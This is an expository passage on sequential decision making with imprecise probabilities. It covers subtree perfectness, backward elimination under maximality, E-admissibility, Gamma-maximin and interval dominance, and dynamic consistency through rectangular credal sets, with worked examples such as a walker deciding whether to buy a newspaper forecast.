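Whether planning ahead agrees with choosing step by step depends on a few properties of a person's choice function, the rule that returns the acceptable gambles from any set once she has learned some event. Huntley and Troffaes identified these properties without assuming that she has probabilities, utilities or even a ranking of her options. In their normal form, she lists the gambles of all the plans in a decision tree, applies her choice function to the list and keeps every plan whose gamble is acceptable.

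### Subtree perfectness

Suppose a guest can take scones now, or wait and choose between cake and ice cream. She plans to refuse the scones and have the ice cream. Her solution is subtree perfect if she would also have accepted only the ice cream when offered just cake and ice cream. If she would have preferred the cake, or found both acceptable, it isn't. Huntley and Troffaes adapted the idea from Reinhard Selten's work on games in which players move in turn. Selten called an equilibrium subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every later part of the game that is a game in its own right.

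Write norm(T) for the set of acceptable plans in a tree T, and T_N for the subtree that starts at node N. To restrict norm(T) to N, take the acceptable plans that reach N and cut away everything before it. The normal form is subtree perfect if, for every tree T and every node N that at least one acceptable plan reaches,

norm(T) restricted to N = norm(T_N).

The extensive-form definition uses the pruned tree ext(T) instead of norm(T) but is otherwise the same, and it coincides with Hammond's consistency. Under either definition, the person gets the same result whether she solves the whole tree and then looks at the subtree, or solves the subtree on its own.

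The normal form and the extensive form are equivalent if, for every tree T,

norm(T) = the set of all plans that stay within ext(T).

If a choice function's normal form is subtree perfect, it has an equivalent extensive form that is also subtree perfect. Whenever two forms are equivalent, either both are subtree perfect or neither is. So if a choice function's normal form is not subtree perfect, a person can't reproduce it by considering only the subtree at each choice.

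It matters here that the normal form comes from a choice function. The walker described earlier, who has bought a newspaper, accepts exactly two plans: to do what the forecast suggests, or to do the opposite. After either forecast, both actions remain open to her, as they might if she faced the waterproof decision alone, so her solution can be subtree perfect. Yet no pruned tree allows exactly those two plans. A subtree perfect choice function never produces such a set, because at a chance node it accepts every combination of acceptable subplans.

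### Three properties of a choice function

The set C(G | A) consists of the gambles the person accepts from a finite set G after learning A. The set [G, Z] consists of the gambles that pay the same as some member of G if A occurs and the same as Z if it does not. Huntley and Troffaes prove that the normal form is subtree perfect if and only if the choice function has three properties.

- Conditioning: if X and Y are both in G and pay the same whenever A occurs, and C(G | A) contains X, then it also contains Y.
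- Intersection: if F is a subset of G and C(G | A) contains any member of F, then C(F | A) = C(G | A) ∩ F.
- Mixture: if, after B, it is still possible for A to occur and for A not to occur, then C([G, Z] | B) = [C(G | A ∩ B), Z].

Conditioning is hard to reject, since a person who knows that A has occurred has no reason to distinguish X from Y. Intersection is the property that followed from Hammond's argument, now made conditional on the events she has learned. Mixture, a form of the sure-thing principle, means that once A has occurred, what the person would have received without A makes no difference to what she accepts.

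Huntley and Troffaes use only two small trees to show that the properties are necessary. One closely resembles the tree from which Hammond derived a ranking, where a second decision node offers only the members of F, and it yields the intersection property in the same way.

The other tree begins with a chance node. If A occurs, the person chooses from G, and otherwise she receives Z. Solving the whole tree gives C([G, Z] | B), and solving the subtree after A gives C(G | A ∩ B), so subtree perfectness implies the mixture property. The same tree shows that subtree perfectness also implies conditioning. If X and Y give the same reward on A, then "X if A, otherwise Z" and "Y if A, otherwise Z" are the same gamble, so the person must accept both plans or neither.

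The proof that the properties are sufficient works from the end of the tree to its start. Suppose that in every subtree one step after the first node, restricting the solution to a branch gives that branch's own solution. If the first node is a decision node, the intersection property implies that the acceptable gambles of the whole tree are exactly those of its branches, leaving out any branch with no gamble that is acceptable in the whole tree. If it is a chance node, the mixture property lets us hold the other branches fixed and solve one branch at a time. The intersection property then lets us combine the results, and the acceptable plans are all the combinations of acceptable subplans. In both cases, the assumed property also holds for the whole tree.

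Hammond reached almost the same conditions from the extensive form, but his formal definition of consequentialism allows a person to keep one of two plans that lead to the same gamble and discard the other. Huntley and Troffaes get an exact match between the two approaches by requiring the person to keep both plans or discard both.

### Why an incomplete ranking is enough to break it

A choice function has the intersection property exactly when it always picks the best gambles in a complete and transitive ranking. Hammond's argument proves that the property implies such a ranking. For the converse, suppose that a person always accepts the best gambles in such a ranking, and that one of the best gambles in G is also in F. Nothing in F ranks above it, so the best gambles in F are those ranked equal to it, and these are also among the best in G. Any criterion that leaves some gambles unranked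 therefore fails to be subtree perfect in some tree.

Huntley and Troffaes give an example with three gambles, X, Y and Z, and no probabilities. A person chooses by pointwise dominance, which rejects a gamble only if an alternative pays at least as much in every state and more in some state. She can take Z at once or go on to a node N, where she chooses between X and Y. Z dominates X, but Y is not comparable to either. For instance, on a coin toss, Z might pay 3 either way, X 2 either way, and Y 5 on heads and nothing on tails.

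At N alone, she accepts X and Y. In the whole tree she accepts Y and Z, because Z rules out X. Restricted to N, the solution of the whole tree is just Y, so

norm(T) restricted to N = {Y}, but norm(T_N) = {X, Y}.

No chance node separates the two decisions, so this failure does not depend on the mixture property. If she chooses afresh at N, she may pass up Z to get Y but end up with X, which is worth 1 less than Z whatever happens.

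E-admissibility fails in the same way. In the earlier table of coin gambles, where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, it accepts the sure 2.35 (gamble 5) when the only alternative is gamble 2, which pays 4 on tails. If we add gamble 3, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, it rejects the sure amount but still accepts gamble 2. Interval dominance accepts both gambles 3 and 4 when they are the only options, but rejects gamble 4 once the sure 2.35 is available.

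### Eliminating plans from the end of the tree

With a single probability distribution, backward induction replaces each node with a number. A choice function generally provides no such number, so Huntley and Troffaes carry sets of plans backwards, adapting a method by Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos. Starting from the right, they list the plans in each node's subtree, leaving out any that contain an eliminated subplan. They then apply the choice function, given the events leading to that node, and pass the acceptable plans one step to the left. The method works for a choice function if, in every tree, it finds exactly the plans in norm(T).

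Huntley and Troffaes show that this happens if and only if the choice function satisfies four conditions.

- Backward conditioning: the conditioning property holds for X and Y whenever X could be part of an acceptable plan in some larger tree that branches on A.
- Insensitivity to omission: if C(G | A) ⊆ F ⊆ G, then C(F | A) = C(G | A).
- Preservation under addition: if F ⊆ G, then C(G | A) ∩ F ⊆ C(F | A).
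- Backward mixture: with the same provisos as for mixture, C([G, Z] | B) ⊆ [C(G | A ∩ B), Z].

Insensitivity to omission means that removing unacceptable gambles from the menu doesn't change which of the others are acceptable. Preservation under addition means that an unacceptable gamble can't become acceptable when the menu grows. Together, they are equivalent to path independence, which means that a person can divide a menu into parts, choose the acceptable gambles from each part, choose again among those, and get the same result as choosing from the whole menu. Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, repeats a caveat from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner may reasonably change his order after noticing extra dishes that he doesn't want, because he can infer something about the restaurant's quality from them. Path independence is plausible only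 when the menu carries no such information.

Backward mixture is half of the mixture property. It requires that a gamble unacceptable after A stay unacceptable as part of a larger plan, but a gamble acceptable after A may become unacceptable in the larger plan.

Subtree perfectness implies all four conditions, but the converse is false, because pointwise dominance satisfies all four and is not subtree perfect. In the three-gamble tree, the method keeps X and Y at node N, then compares both with Z at the start of the tree and removes X. That leaves Y and Z, which is the correct normal form solution.

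A choice function that satisfies the four conditions has a weaker kind of consistency. For every node N that an acceptable plan reaches,

norm(T) restricted to N ⊆ norm(T_N).

A person who follows an acceptable plan therefore never reaches a node where the rest of it is unacceptable. But at a later node she may also find other options acceptable, including some she ruled out at the start. She can't safely choose among them arbitrarily, because the method gives the right answer only if she compares whole subplans again at every node.

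This matters at chance nodes as well. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the probability of an unrelated event E is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4. After heads, a person can take 0.45 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if E occurs. After tails, she can take 0.45 or a bet that pays 1 if E does not occur. At each node the bet's expected value ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, so maximality and E-admissibility both accept either option. But if E has probability q, the plan to bet both times has an expected value at the start of

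0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5,

whatever q is. It beats taking 0.45 both times under every distribution. Backward elimination discards the plan to take 0.45 both times when it compares the four combinations at the coin toss, but a person who makes each choice separately may carry out exactly that plan.

Free choice at each node would be safer if the reverse inclusion held, so that everything acceptable at N continued some plan acceptable at the start. Huntley finds that this holds for the rule that ignores probabilities and maximises the worst possible reward. It also holds for the rule that maximises the best possible reward, but not for the usual compromises, which maximise a weighted average of the best and worst rewards.

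### The four criteria

Huntley and Troffaes then tested the four standard criteria against these conditions for any closed, convex credal set in which every distribution gives every state a positive probability. Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy all the conditions, while interval dominance and Gamma-maximin violate backward mixture.

Maximality is path independent because "better under every distribution" is a transitive relation. If an unacceptable option beats some gamble, then an acceptable option beats it too, so dropping the unacceptable ones rescues nothing. For backward mixture, suppose that X beats Y once A and B have occurred, so that L(X − Y | A ∩ B) > 0, where L is the lower prevision. Now put each of them into a larger plan that pays Z if A does not occur. The two plans differ only on A, and their difference D satisfies

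L(D | B) ≥ L(A | B) × L(X − Y | A ∩ B) > 0,

where L(A | B) is the lowest probability of A given B. The plan with X therefore beats the plan with Y in the larger tree too. If the lowest probability of A is zero, this argument breaks down, as it does for expected utility.

An option is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Huntley and Troffaes treat E-admissibility as a union of expected utility rules, one for each distribution. Each rule satisfies all four conditions, and the conditions carry over to the union.

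The counterexample for interval dominance has two independent events, A and B. The probability of A lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and the probability of B is 1/2. If B occurs, the person chooses between X and Y. Otherwise, she receives Z.

| Gamble | Pays if A | Pays if not A | Lower prevision | Upper prevision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
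| X if B, otherwise Z | 1 if B, otherwise 4 | 1 if B, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y if B, otherwise Z | 3.5 if B, otherwise 4 | 1.5 if B, otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Once B has occurred, interval dominance rejects X, because Y is worth at least 2 and X is worth only 1. Before she learns whether B has occurred, the plan with Y is worth at least 1.5 and the plan with X at most 2, so interval dominance accepts both. So backward elimination would discard the plan with X, which the normal form keeps.

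Both plans include the gamble Z, whose value rises with the probability of A. Interval dominance uses the low value of Z for one plan and the high value for the other, although no single distribution gives both. Maximality uses the difference between the plans, so Z cancels out. This difference is always at least 0.5 in favour of Y.

Still, interval dominance is useful as a filter. Every maximal plan survives backward elimination by interval dominance, so a person can use this simpler comparison throughout the tree, then apply maximality once at the end to get exactly the maximal plans. Similarly, she can eliminate backward using maximality, then apply E-admissibility at the end to get exactly the E-admissible plans.

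Gamma-maximin ranks every gamble, so it is path independent, and it also satisfies conditioning. But it can fail worse than interval dominance does, because backward elimination may miss every plan that is best at the start. For example, in the version of Ellsberg's urn where a yellow marble pays 1, backward elimination discards the bet on blue that was part of the best plan.

The next table compares the criteria with expected utility. All of them satisfy conditioning.

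| Criterion | Intersection | Mixture | Subtree perfect | Backward elimination works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximality | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| E-admissibility | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gamma-maximin | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interval dominance | No | No | No | No |

A "no" in the table means the criterion fails for some trees and some credal sets. Huntley notes that some of these criteria can still be subtree perfect in special cases.

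### The lake district with imprecise probabilities

With exact probabilities, the walker in the lake district should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2 utiles. Huntley and Troffaes solve the problem again for a walker who only partly trusts those probabilities. With probability 0.9 they are right, and with probability 0.1 the forecast and the weather follow some other distribution, about which she knows nothing. This is a contamination model. If E is the expected value under the original probabilities, the lower prevision of a gamble Z is

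L(Z) = 0.9 × E(Z) + 0.1 × (the lowest reward that Z can pay).

X is the payoff from taking the waterproof and Y the payoff from leaving it, before subtracting the price c of the newspaper. Taking it is better by 5 in rain and worse by 5 in dry weather. Without a forecast, rain has an original probability of 0.5, so L(X − Y) and L(Y − X) are both −0.5. Neither action has a higher expected payoff under every distribution, so maximality accepts both.

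After a forecast, the walker needs conditional lower previsions. For an event S, the contamination model gives

L(Z | S) = (0.9 × E(Z on S) + 0.1 × (the lowest reward Z can pay on S)) ÷ (0.9 × p(S) + 0.1),

where "Z on S" pays the same as Z if S occurs and nothing otherwise. The forecast predicts rain with an original probability of 0.6. In that case,

L(X − Y | rain forecast) = (0.9 × 1.2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.91,

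so she takes the waterproof. After a dry forecast,

L(Y − X | dry forecast) = (0.9 × 1.2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.46 ≈ 1.26,

so she leaves it. Among the four plans that buy the newspaper, only the one that follows its advice survives.

At the start, the walker compares this plan with the two that skip the newspaper. Before subtracting the price of the paper, the advantage of following the forecast over always taking the waterproof has a lower prevision of 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.58 and an upper prevision of 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.58. The figures are the same if the alternative is always leaving the waterproof behind, so the answer depends on the price of the paper.

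| Price of the newspaper | Plans that maximality accepts |
|---|---|
| Below 29/50 (0.58) | Buy it and follow the forecast |
| From 29/50 to 79/50 (0.58 to 1.58) | Buy it and follow the forecast, or skip it and either take or leave the waterproof |
| Above 79/50 (1.58) | Skip it and either take or leave the waterproof |

Comparing all six plans at once gives the same result at every price. The old threshold of 1.2 has become a range one utile wide, but the walker's doubts don't affect what she does after she gets a forecast, though they would with more contamination. If the share is ε instead of 0.1, both conditional comparisons depend on the sign of 6 − 31ε. Once ε reaches 6/31, or about 19 percent, she may take or leave the waterproof after either forecast. The lower price threshold also falls to zero at that point, so no positive price makes the newspaper clearly worth buying.

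Imprecise probabilities can still leave only one maximal plan. Huntley and Troffaes give the example of an oil prospector, with amounts in units of $10,000. Drilling costs 7 and returns 0, 12 or 27, and she can test the site first for a further 1. After the worst test result, the expected profit from drilling lies between −0.96 and 1.15, so she may drill or stop. After either of the other results, she should drill. At the start, the option to stop after the worst result saves her at most 0.21 on average, which is less than the cost of the test, so the only maximal plan is to drill without testing.

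The normal form can also give odd results, even for criteria that pass. Huntley and Troffaes note that maximality and E-admissibility can allow a person to pay for information that seems irrelevant. Suppose the walker has no newspaper but can pay 0.1 utiles to toss a fair coin, unrelated to the weather, and take or leave the waterproof depending on the result. After the fee, the toss has an expected advantage over definitely taking the waterproof of between −0.35 and 0.15, depending on the distribution, and the range is the same for its advantage over definitely leaving it. Neither action beats the toss under every distribution, so maximality accepts the toss. E-admissibility rejects this particular purchase, because under each distribution the better of the two actions does at least as well as the toss even before the fee is subtracted.

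### Giving up ordering or giving up independence

Maximality and E-admissibility aren't subtree perfect because they don't provide a complete ordering, whereas Gamma-maximin fails because it violates a form of independence. Before these theorems, Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, had argued that giving up ordering does less damage than giving up independence. Most attempts to accommodate the choices in Allais's and Ellsberg's examples had kept a complete ordering and weakened independence, which he held leads to incoherence in sequential problems.

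The argument depends on indifference. Under Gamma-maximin, swapping equally ranked options at later decision nodes can change the value of the tree, although it seems that a complete ranking should rule this out. In the earlier problem with a fair coin and the event E, lowering the sure amount from 0.45 to 0.25 makes it rank equally with the bet at each later node, because both then have a lower prevision of 0.25. At the start, however, the plan to bet both times has a lower prevision of 0.5, and replacing the bet with the sure amount at both nodes halves this to 0.25.

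When the sure amount is 0.45, someone who uses E-admissibility accepts both it and the bet at each node, but she isn't indifferent between them, since she would still accept both if one paid slightly more. So she has no reason to think she can swap one for the other without changing the value of the tree.

One reply is that an indifferent person can let her original plan break the tie. She would then bet at both nodes, and swapping the options would no longer be harmless. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, defends an earlier claim that Seidenfeld's proof is invalid. Seidenfeld had responded that the proof only concerns agents whose preferences stay stable throughout the decision process, and Rabinowicz tries to answer this by clarifying what stability involves. If a person always breaks a tie the same way to protect her plan, it is debatable whether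 she is still indifferent at that node. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* also treats the central question as how to model future choices between branches that an agent ranks as equal. On that reading, Seidenfeld's argument is much more persuasive than its critics have supposed.

A more recent argument supports Seidenfeld's case against giving up independence. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, derives a variant of independence from fairly weak assumptions about sequential choice and uses it to argue against the preferences in both Allais's and Ellsberg's examples. The argument does not show that giving up ordering has no drawbacks.

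Hammond used sequential arguments against giving up ordering as well. In the three-gamble tree, the person can pass up Z and finish with X, which is worse than Z in every state. She can avoid this by keeping to her plan to take Y, which is still acceptable to her at node N, where she prefers no other option to it. An agent who uses Gamma-maximin can have more difficulty, because at the later node she may strictly prefer to abandon her plan. Huntley compares a person's present and future selves to two friends. A friend with no firm preference can reasonably go along with what the other wanted, but it is harder to see why someone with a firm preference should give way to a past self. The failures of maximality and E-admissibility are therefore easier to accept, provided that the person remembers her plan and is willing to follow it.

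Seidenfeld's own solution, an extensive form that treats future choices as uncertain events, doesn't require her to do this. At the last decision nodes, the person deletes the unacceptable options. She then replaces each of these nodes with a chance node, whose branches are the remaining options, and assumes complete ignorance about which of them she will take. She works backward through the earlier decision nodes in the same way until she reaches the start. A credal set can represent complete ignorance, which no single distribution can, by including every distribution over the branches. Equal probabilities are the obvious substitute, but they have well-known critics.

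This extensive form is subtree perfect, but Huntley describes a problem with it. Suppose the person uses pointwise dominance and can choose between two incomparable gambles, one paying 4 on heads and the other 4 on tails, either for free or after paying a fee of 1. She might bet on tails if she doesn't pay the fee and on heads if she does. If the coin then lands heads, she would receive nothing without the fee and 3 with it. So the free choice doesn't dominate the paid one, and Seidenfeld's method accepts both. Huntley finds the reasoning hard to dismiss but is uncomfortable with the result. The problem disappears if the person assumes that she would make the same choice at both nodes, but he sees no useful way to extend this assumption to more complicated trees.

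Huntley also considers an extensive form that keeps a branch at a node only if some plan that survives backward elimination in that subtree uses it. This method rejects the fee in the previous example, and it too is subtree perfect. But suppose one node offers the bet on heads for free or the bet on tails for a fee of 1, and another offers tails for free or heads for a fee of 1. Neither option dominates the other at either node, and each node contains one of the free bets, so the method deletes nothing. The person can still pay for a bet that she could have had for free at the other node.

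## When a joint model can be rebuilt from its marginal and conditional parts

Gamma-maximin ranks every gamble, so it causes no inconsistency at decision nodes, and it causes inconsistency at chance nodes only for some credal sets. For the others, the worst cases on the branches combine to give the worst case for the whole plan. A person can split such a set into beliefs about which branch will occur (the marginal part) and beliefs about what follows each branch (the conditional part), then rebuild the same set from the two parts.

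### Two tosses of one coin

A person will see two tosses of a coin. She knows only that the chance of heads, q, is between 0.4 and 0.6 and is the same for both tosses. She has a ticket that pays 1 if the tosses match, and after the first toss she can exchange it for a sure 0.45.

For a given q, the tosses match with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.50 if q is 0.5, and 0.52 if q is 0.4 or 0.6, so the probability of a match lies in [0.50, 0.52]. A Gamma-maximin agent who plans ahead therefore refuses the exchange. But if the first toss lands heads, the ticket pays only if the second does too, which has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The ticket's lower prevision is now 0.40, so she takes the 0.45, as she also does after tails.

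The table gives the expected value of each plan for three values of q, then its lower prevision in two models. In the first, both tosses have the same q. In the second, the probabilities of heads on the first toss, after heads, and after tails can vary separately between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Plan | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | Lower prevision, one coin | Lower prevision, free recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
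| Keep the ticket either way | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Keep it only after heads | 0.43 | 0.475 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Keep it only after tails | 0.54 | 0.475 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Take 0.45 either way | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Backward induction gives the values in the last column. After heads, the worst case for the ticket is q = 0.4, and after tails it is q = 0.6. An agent who combines these worst cases guards against a coin that tends to land on the opposite side from the previous toss. With free recombination, the probability of a match lies in [0.40, 0.60], so the plan that was best with one coin is now the worst.

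No distribution in the original set describes such a coin. For a fixed q, the first toss has no effect on the second. The credal set also contains weighted averages of these distributions, but under an average, a first head is evidence for a high q, so it makes a second head slightly more likely.

The three probabilities can serve as coordinates of a point in a cube. The distributions with a fixed q lie on the cube's diagonal, and their averages lie on a surface beside it. Freely recombining the marginal and conditional parts gives every point in the cube.

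### The weakest combination

Zaffalon and Miranda define dynamic consistency as a property of beliefs. They call an uncertainty model dynamically consistent if it equals the weakest combination of the marginal and conditional information it induces, which is the combination that commits the person to nothing beyond that information. They state the condition for credal sets, lower previsions and sets of desirable gambles.

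Each member of a credal set gives probabilities to the branches S1, S2 and so on, and a conditional distribution after each branch. These parts can be recombined by joining any member's branch probabilities with a conditional distribution for each branch, each taken from any member. The set is dynamically consistent if the distributions formed in this way are exactly those in the original set. Zaffalon and Miranda also take the closed convex hull, but this adds nothing in a finite tree whose branches all have positive lower probability. They say there must be "no 'logical' ties" between the parts. The coin model has such a tie, because the same q must apply after heads and after tails.

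For lower previsions, the condition is

L(Z) = L(L(Z | S)),

where L(Z | S) is the gamble that pays L(Z | S1) if S1 occurs, L(Z | S2) if S2 occurs, and so on. This gamble depends only on which branch occurs, so the outer L uses only the marginal model. With two branches, the right-hand side is the lowest value of p(S1) L(Z | S1) + p(S2) L(Z | S2) over the credal set. For the ticket, the left-hand side is 0.50 and the right-hand side is 0.40.

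The third version starts from the gambles a person is willing to accept, which Williams's theory calls desirable. A coherent set of desirable gambles contains every gamble that can win and cannot lose, but not the gamble that always pays zero. It also contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two of them. Probabilities enter only after the person's highest buying prices have determined her lower previsions.

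The marginal part of such a set consists of the desirable gambles whose payoff depends only on which branch occurs. The part conditional on S1 consists of the desirable gambles that pay zero unless S1 occurs. The weakest combination consists of all sums g + h, where g comes from the marginal part and h is, on each branch, either zero or desirable given that branch. One of the two terms may be missing. The model is dynamically consistent if it contains only these sums.

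Buying the ticket for 0.45 is not such a sum. With one coin, the purchase has a lower prevision of 0.05, so the person accepts it. After heads, the ticket's lower prevision is only 0.40, so she would need a subsidy of at least 0.05 to accept the purchase, and she would need the same after tails. The gamble g would have to pay for these subsidies, so it would lose at least 0.05 whatever happened, and she would not accept it. Her willingness to buy the ticket depends on knowing that both tosses use the same coin, and neither the marginal nor the conditional part includes this information.

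An analyst often has only the marginal and conditional parts and needs a joint model. Walley's marginal extension builds one by treating L(Z) = L(L(Z | S)) as a definition. The result is the least committal joint model that fits the parts, and Zaffalon and Miranda describe it as a generalisation of the law of total expectation. So a model is dynamically consistent in their sense exactly when it is the marginal extension of its own parts. If the analyst also assumes that the parts are stochastically independent under every distribution, the least committal joint model is instead the strong product.

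In the oil prospector's problem, Huntley and Troffaes use marginal extension to build the joint model from bounds on the probabilities of each test result and of the site's richness given each result. The option to stop can save at most 0.21, as given earlier. This limit is the highest probability of the worst test result, 0.222, times the largest average loss from drilling after that result, 0.96.

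These constructions assume a linear utility scale. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) defines marginal extension for nonlinear scales as well, but the result can then be incoherent even if the marginal and conditional parts are coherent.

### Rectangular sets and the order of information

Economists know the same condition as rectangularity, which Zaffalon and Miranda identify, with some caution, with their own condition for credal sets. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, define it for an event tree with any finite number of stages. For a single stage with two branches, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write the condition as

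M = {αp1 + (1 − α)p2 : α in [a, b], p1 in M1, p2 in M2}.

Here M is the credal set, α is the probability of S1, and M1 and M2 are the sets of conditional distributions after S1 and S2. In a larger tree, the condition must hold at every chance node.

Recombination can never remove a distribution. Any member p of the original set satisfies

p = p(S1) p(· | S1) + p(S2) p(· | S2),

so one of the combinations consists of p's own marginal and its own conditionals, which give back p. The new members are those that combine one distribution's marginal with what Epstein and Schneider call "foreign" conditionals. A set is rectangular if it already contains all of them. Because recombination can only enlarge a set, it can only lower a gamble's lower prevision and raise its upper prevision.

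Every credal set has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Epstein and Schneider show that the hull has the same one-step-ahead beliefs as the original set, that is, the same ranges of probability for what happens next at each point in the tree. It is also the largest set with those beliefs. Each specification of one-step-ahead beliefs determines exactly one rectangular set, so an analyst can specify the beliefs freely and work backwards to the set. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) derives the hull from axioms about a group of experts, adding experts until the group's set of opinions is rectangular.

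Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, describe recombination as pasting. Pasting a distribution q into a distribution p after an event replaces p's conditional distribution within the event with q's, but keeps p's probability for the event and p's probabilities outside it. A set of distributions is rectangular if pasting one member into another always produces a member of the set.

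They apply this to Ellsberg's urn, in which red has probability 1/3 and blue has a probability b between 0 and 2/3. Suppose the person will first learn whether the marble is yellow. Paste the distribution with blue probability b′ into the one with blue probability b after the event "not yellow". The result gives red the probability

(1/3 + b) ÷ (1 + 3b′),

which equals 1/3 only if b = b′. So no part of the original set that contains more than one distribution is rectangular. The hull includes distributions that give red any probability from 1/9 (b = 0 and b′ = 2/3) to 1 (b = 2/3 and b′ = 0), although the person knows that exactly a third of the marbles are red.

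If the person first learns whether the marble is red, the original set is already rectangular. The marginal probability of red is exactly 1/3, and only the split between blue and yellow, given that the marble is not red, is uncertain, so recombining the marginal and conditional probabilities produces no new distributions. Rectangularity therefore depends on both the credal set and the order in which information arrives. If the person learns everything in one step, every credal set is rectangular.

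The order in which information arrives also matters in the coin example. If the person first learns whether the tosses match, the marginal model alone determines the ticket's value, and the ticket's lower prevision stays at 0.50 under recombination. If the person sees the tosses one at a time, recombination lowers it to 0.40.

Epstein and Le Breton proved that dynamically consistent beliefs must be a single probability distribution. As Riedel and colleagues point out, their theorem requires consistency for every possible flow of information. Epstein and Schneider require it only for the flow in one given tree, so rectangular sets are compatible with the theorem.

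Whether a rectangular set makes sense depends on what the person knows about how the probabilities on different branches are related. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of an upward move can be anywhere in the same interval around 1/2, whatever has happened so far. If the interval is [0.4, 0.6], two steps of this "ambiguous random walk" give the full cube of the coin example. The range of [0.40, 0.60] for two matching moves is then correct, since the probability at one step does not restrict the probability at the next. For a single coin with a fixed bias, the same range ignores the person's knowledge that the probability of heads is the same on both tosses.

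The contamination model in the lake district problem isn't rectangular either. The advantage of following the forecast over always taking the waterproof has a lower prevision of 0.58, before subtracting the price of the newspaper. The two plans differ only after a dry forecast, where the advantage has a conditional lower prevision of about 1.26. The lowest probability of a dry forecast is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so marginal extension gives only 0.36 × 1.26, or about 0.45. We get 1.26 by putting all the contamination on rain after a dry forecast, but 0.36 by putting it all on a forecast of rain, and no distribution in the original set does both. For a walker who uses maximality, marginal extension would lower the price below which the newspaper is clearly worth buying from 0.58 to about 0.45.

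### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

Epstein and Schneider derive rectangularity from axioms about preference. They fix an event tree and consider acts, each of which specifies what a person consumes at every time in every state. Consumption can also be a lottery with known probabilities. The person ranks acts at every point in the tree, and these rankings satisfy five axioms.

- Conditional preference: the ranking at any point depends only on what the person knows there and on how the acts continue from there.
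- Multiple priors: each ranking satisfies the axioms from which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived Gamma-maximin.
- Risk preference: the ranking of acts that involve only known probabilities is the same in every state and at every time.
- Dynamic consistency: if two acts agree up to the present, and the person will find the first at least as good at the next step whatever happens, she finds it at least as good now. If she will also find it strictly better throughout some event that she does not treat as negligible, she strictly prefers it now.
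- Full support: at the start, she treats no event in the tree as negligible.

The first axiom is consequentialism in Machina's sense. The second requires the person's ranking of acts to be complete, transitive and continuous, and never to place an act below one whose payoffs are worse in every state. It also requires that mixing two acts with the same known lottery never reverse the preference between them, that hedging between two acts never give something worse than both, and that the person strictly prefer at least one act to another. The risk axiom is needed because people in the model consume at many times. Epstein and Schneider note that it is unnecessary if consumption occurs only at the end.

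They prove that the five axioms hold if and only if the person has a closed, convex, rectangular credal set, in which every distribution gives every event in the tree a positive probability, and values an act h at time t by the lowest expected value of

u(h_t) + βu(h_{t+1}) + β²u(h_{t+2}) + …

over the updated set. Here u is a utility function, β is a positive discount factor, and she updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule. The credal set and β are unique, and u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The value also has a recursive form,

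V_t(h) = the lowest expected value of u(h_t) + βV_{t+1}(h),

where the minimum is now over one-step-ahead beliefs only. This is the equation that backward induction solves.

Riedel and colleagues prove a similar theorem with a short argument that shows why dynamic consistency requires rectangularity. They replace the rest of an act after each branch with a fixed lottery that the person finds equally good at that point. By dynamic consistency, she must also find the original act and its replacement equally good before she learns the branch. So the lower prevision of every act equals the value built up from its branches. A closed convex credal set is determined by its lower previsions, so the original set and the recombined set must be the same.

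In the simpler case where consumption comes only at the end, a person who maximises expected utility at every point in the tree is dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule. Similarly, a person who uses Gamma-maximin at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if her credal set is rectangular and she updates each member by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker with observing earlier, in a special setting, that rectangular sets imply dynamic consistency.

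The theorem still allows Ellsberg's choices in some cases, because the sure-thing principle has to hold only for the events that the tree reveals along the way, not within a single step. A person who will learn the marble's colour all at once can still show Ellsberg's pattern, but a rectangular set rules out the pattern if she first learns whether the marble is yellow.

### Local choices at chance nodes

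Suppose a chance node has finitely many branches, each with a positive lower probability. After each branch, the person chooses from that branch's finite set of gambles, so a plan consists of one gamble from each set. If the joint model is the marginal extension of its parts, the plans that are optimal at the start are exactly the combinations of locally optimal choices. This holds under maximality and E-admissibility as well as Gamma-maximin.

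For Gamma-maximin, marginal extension gives

L(X) = the lowest value of m1 L(X1 | S1) + … + mn L(Xn | Sn),

where m1, …, mn are the branch probabilities and the minimum is over the marginal model. Suppose that replacing Xj by Yj raises the conditional lower prevision on branch j by d. Then the sum rises by at least L(Sj) × d for every choice of branch probabilities, where L(Sj) is the lowest probability of Sj, so its minimum rises by at least as much. A plan with a suboptimal choice on any branch is therefore suboptimal as a whole. All plans that combine locally optimal choices have the same conditional lower previsions, so they tie for the highest value.

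For maximality, compare X with another plan Y. By marginal extension, L(Y − X) is the lowest value of

m1 L(Y1 − X1 | S1) + … + mn L(Yn − Xn | Sn).

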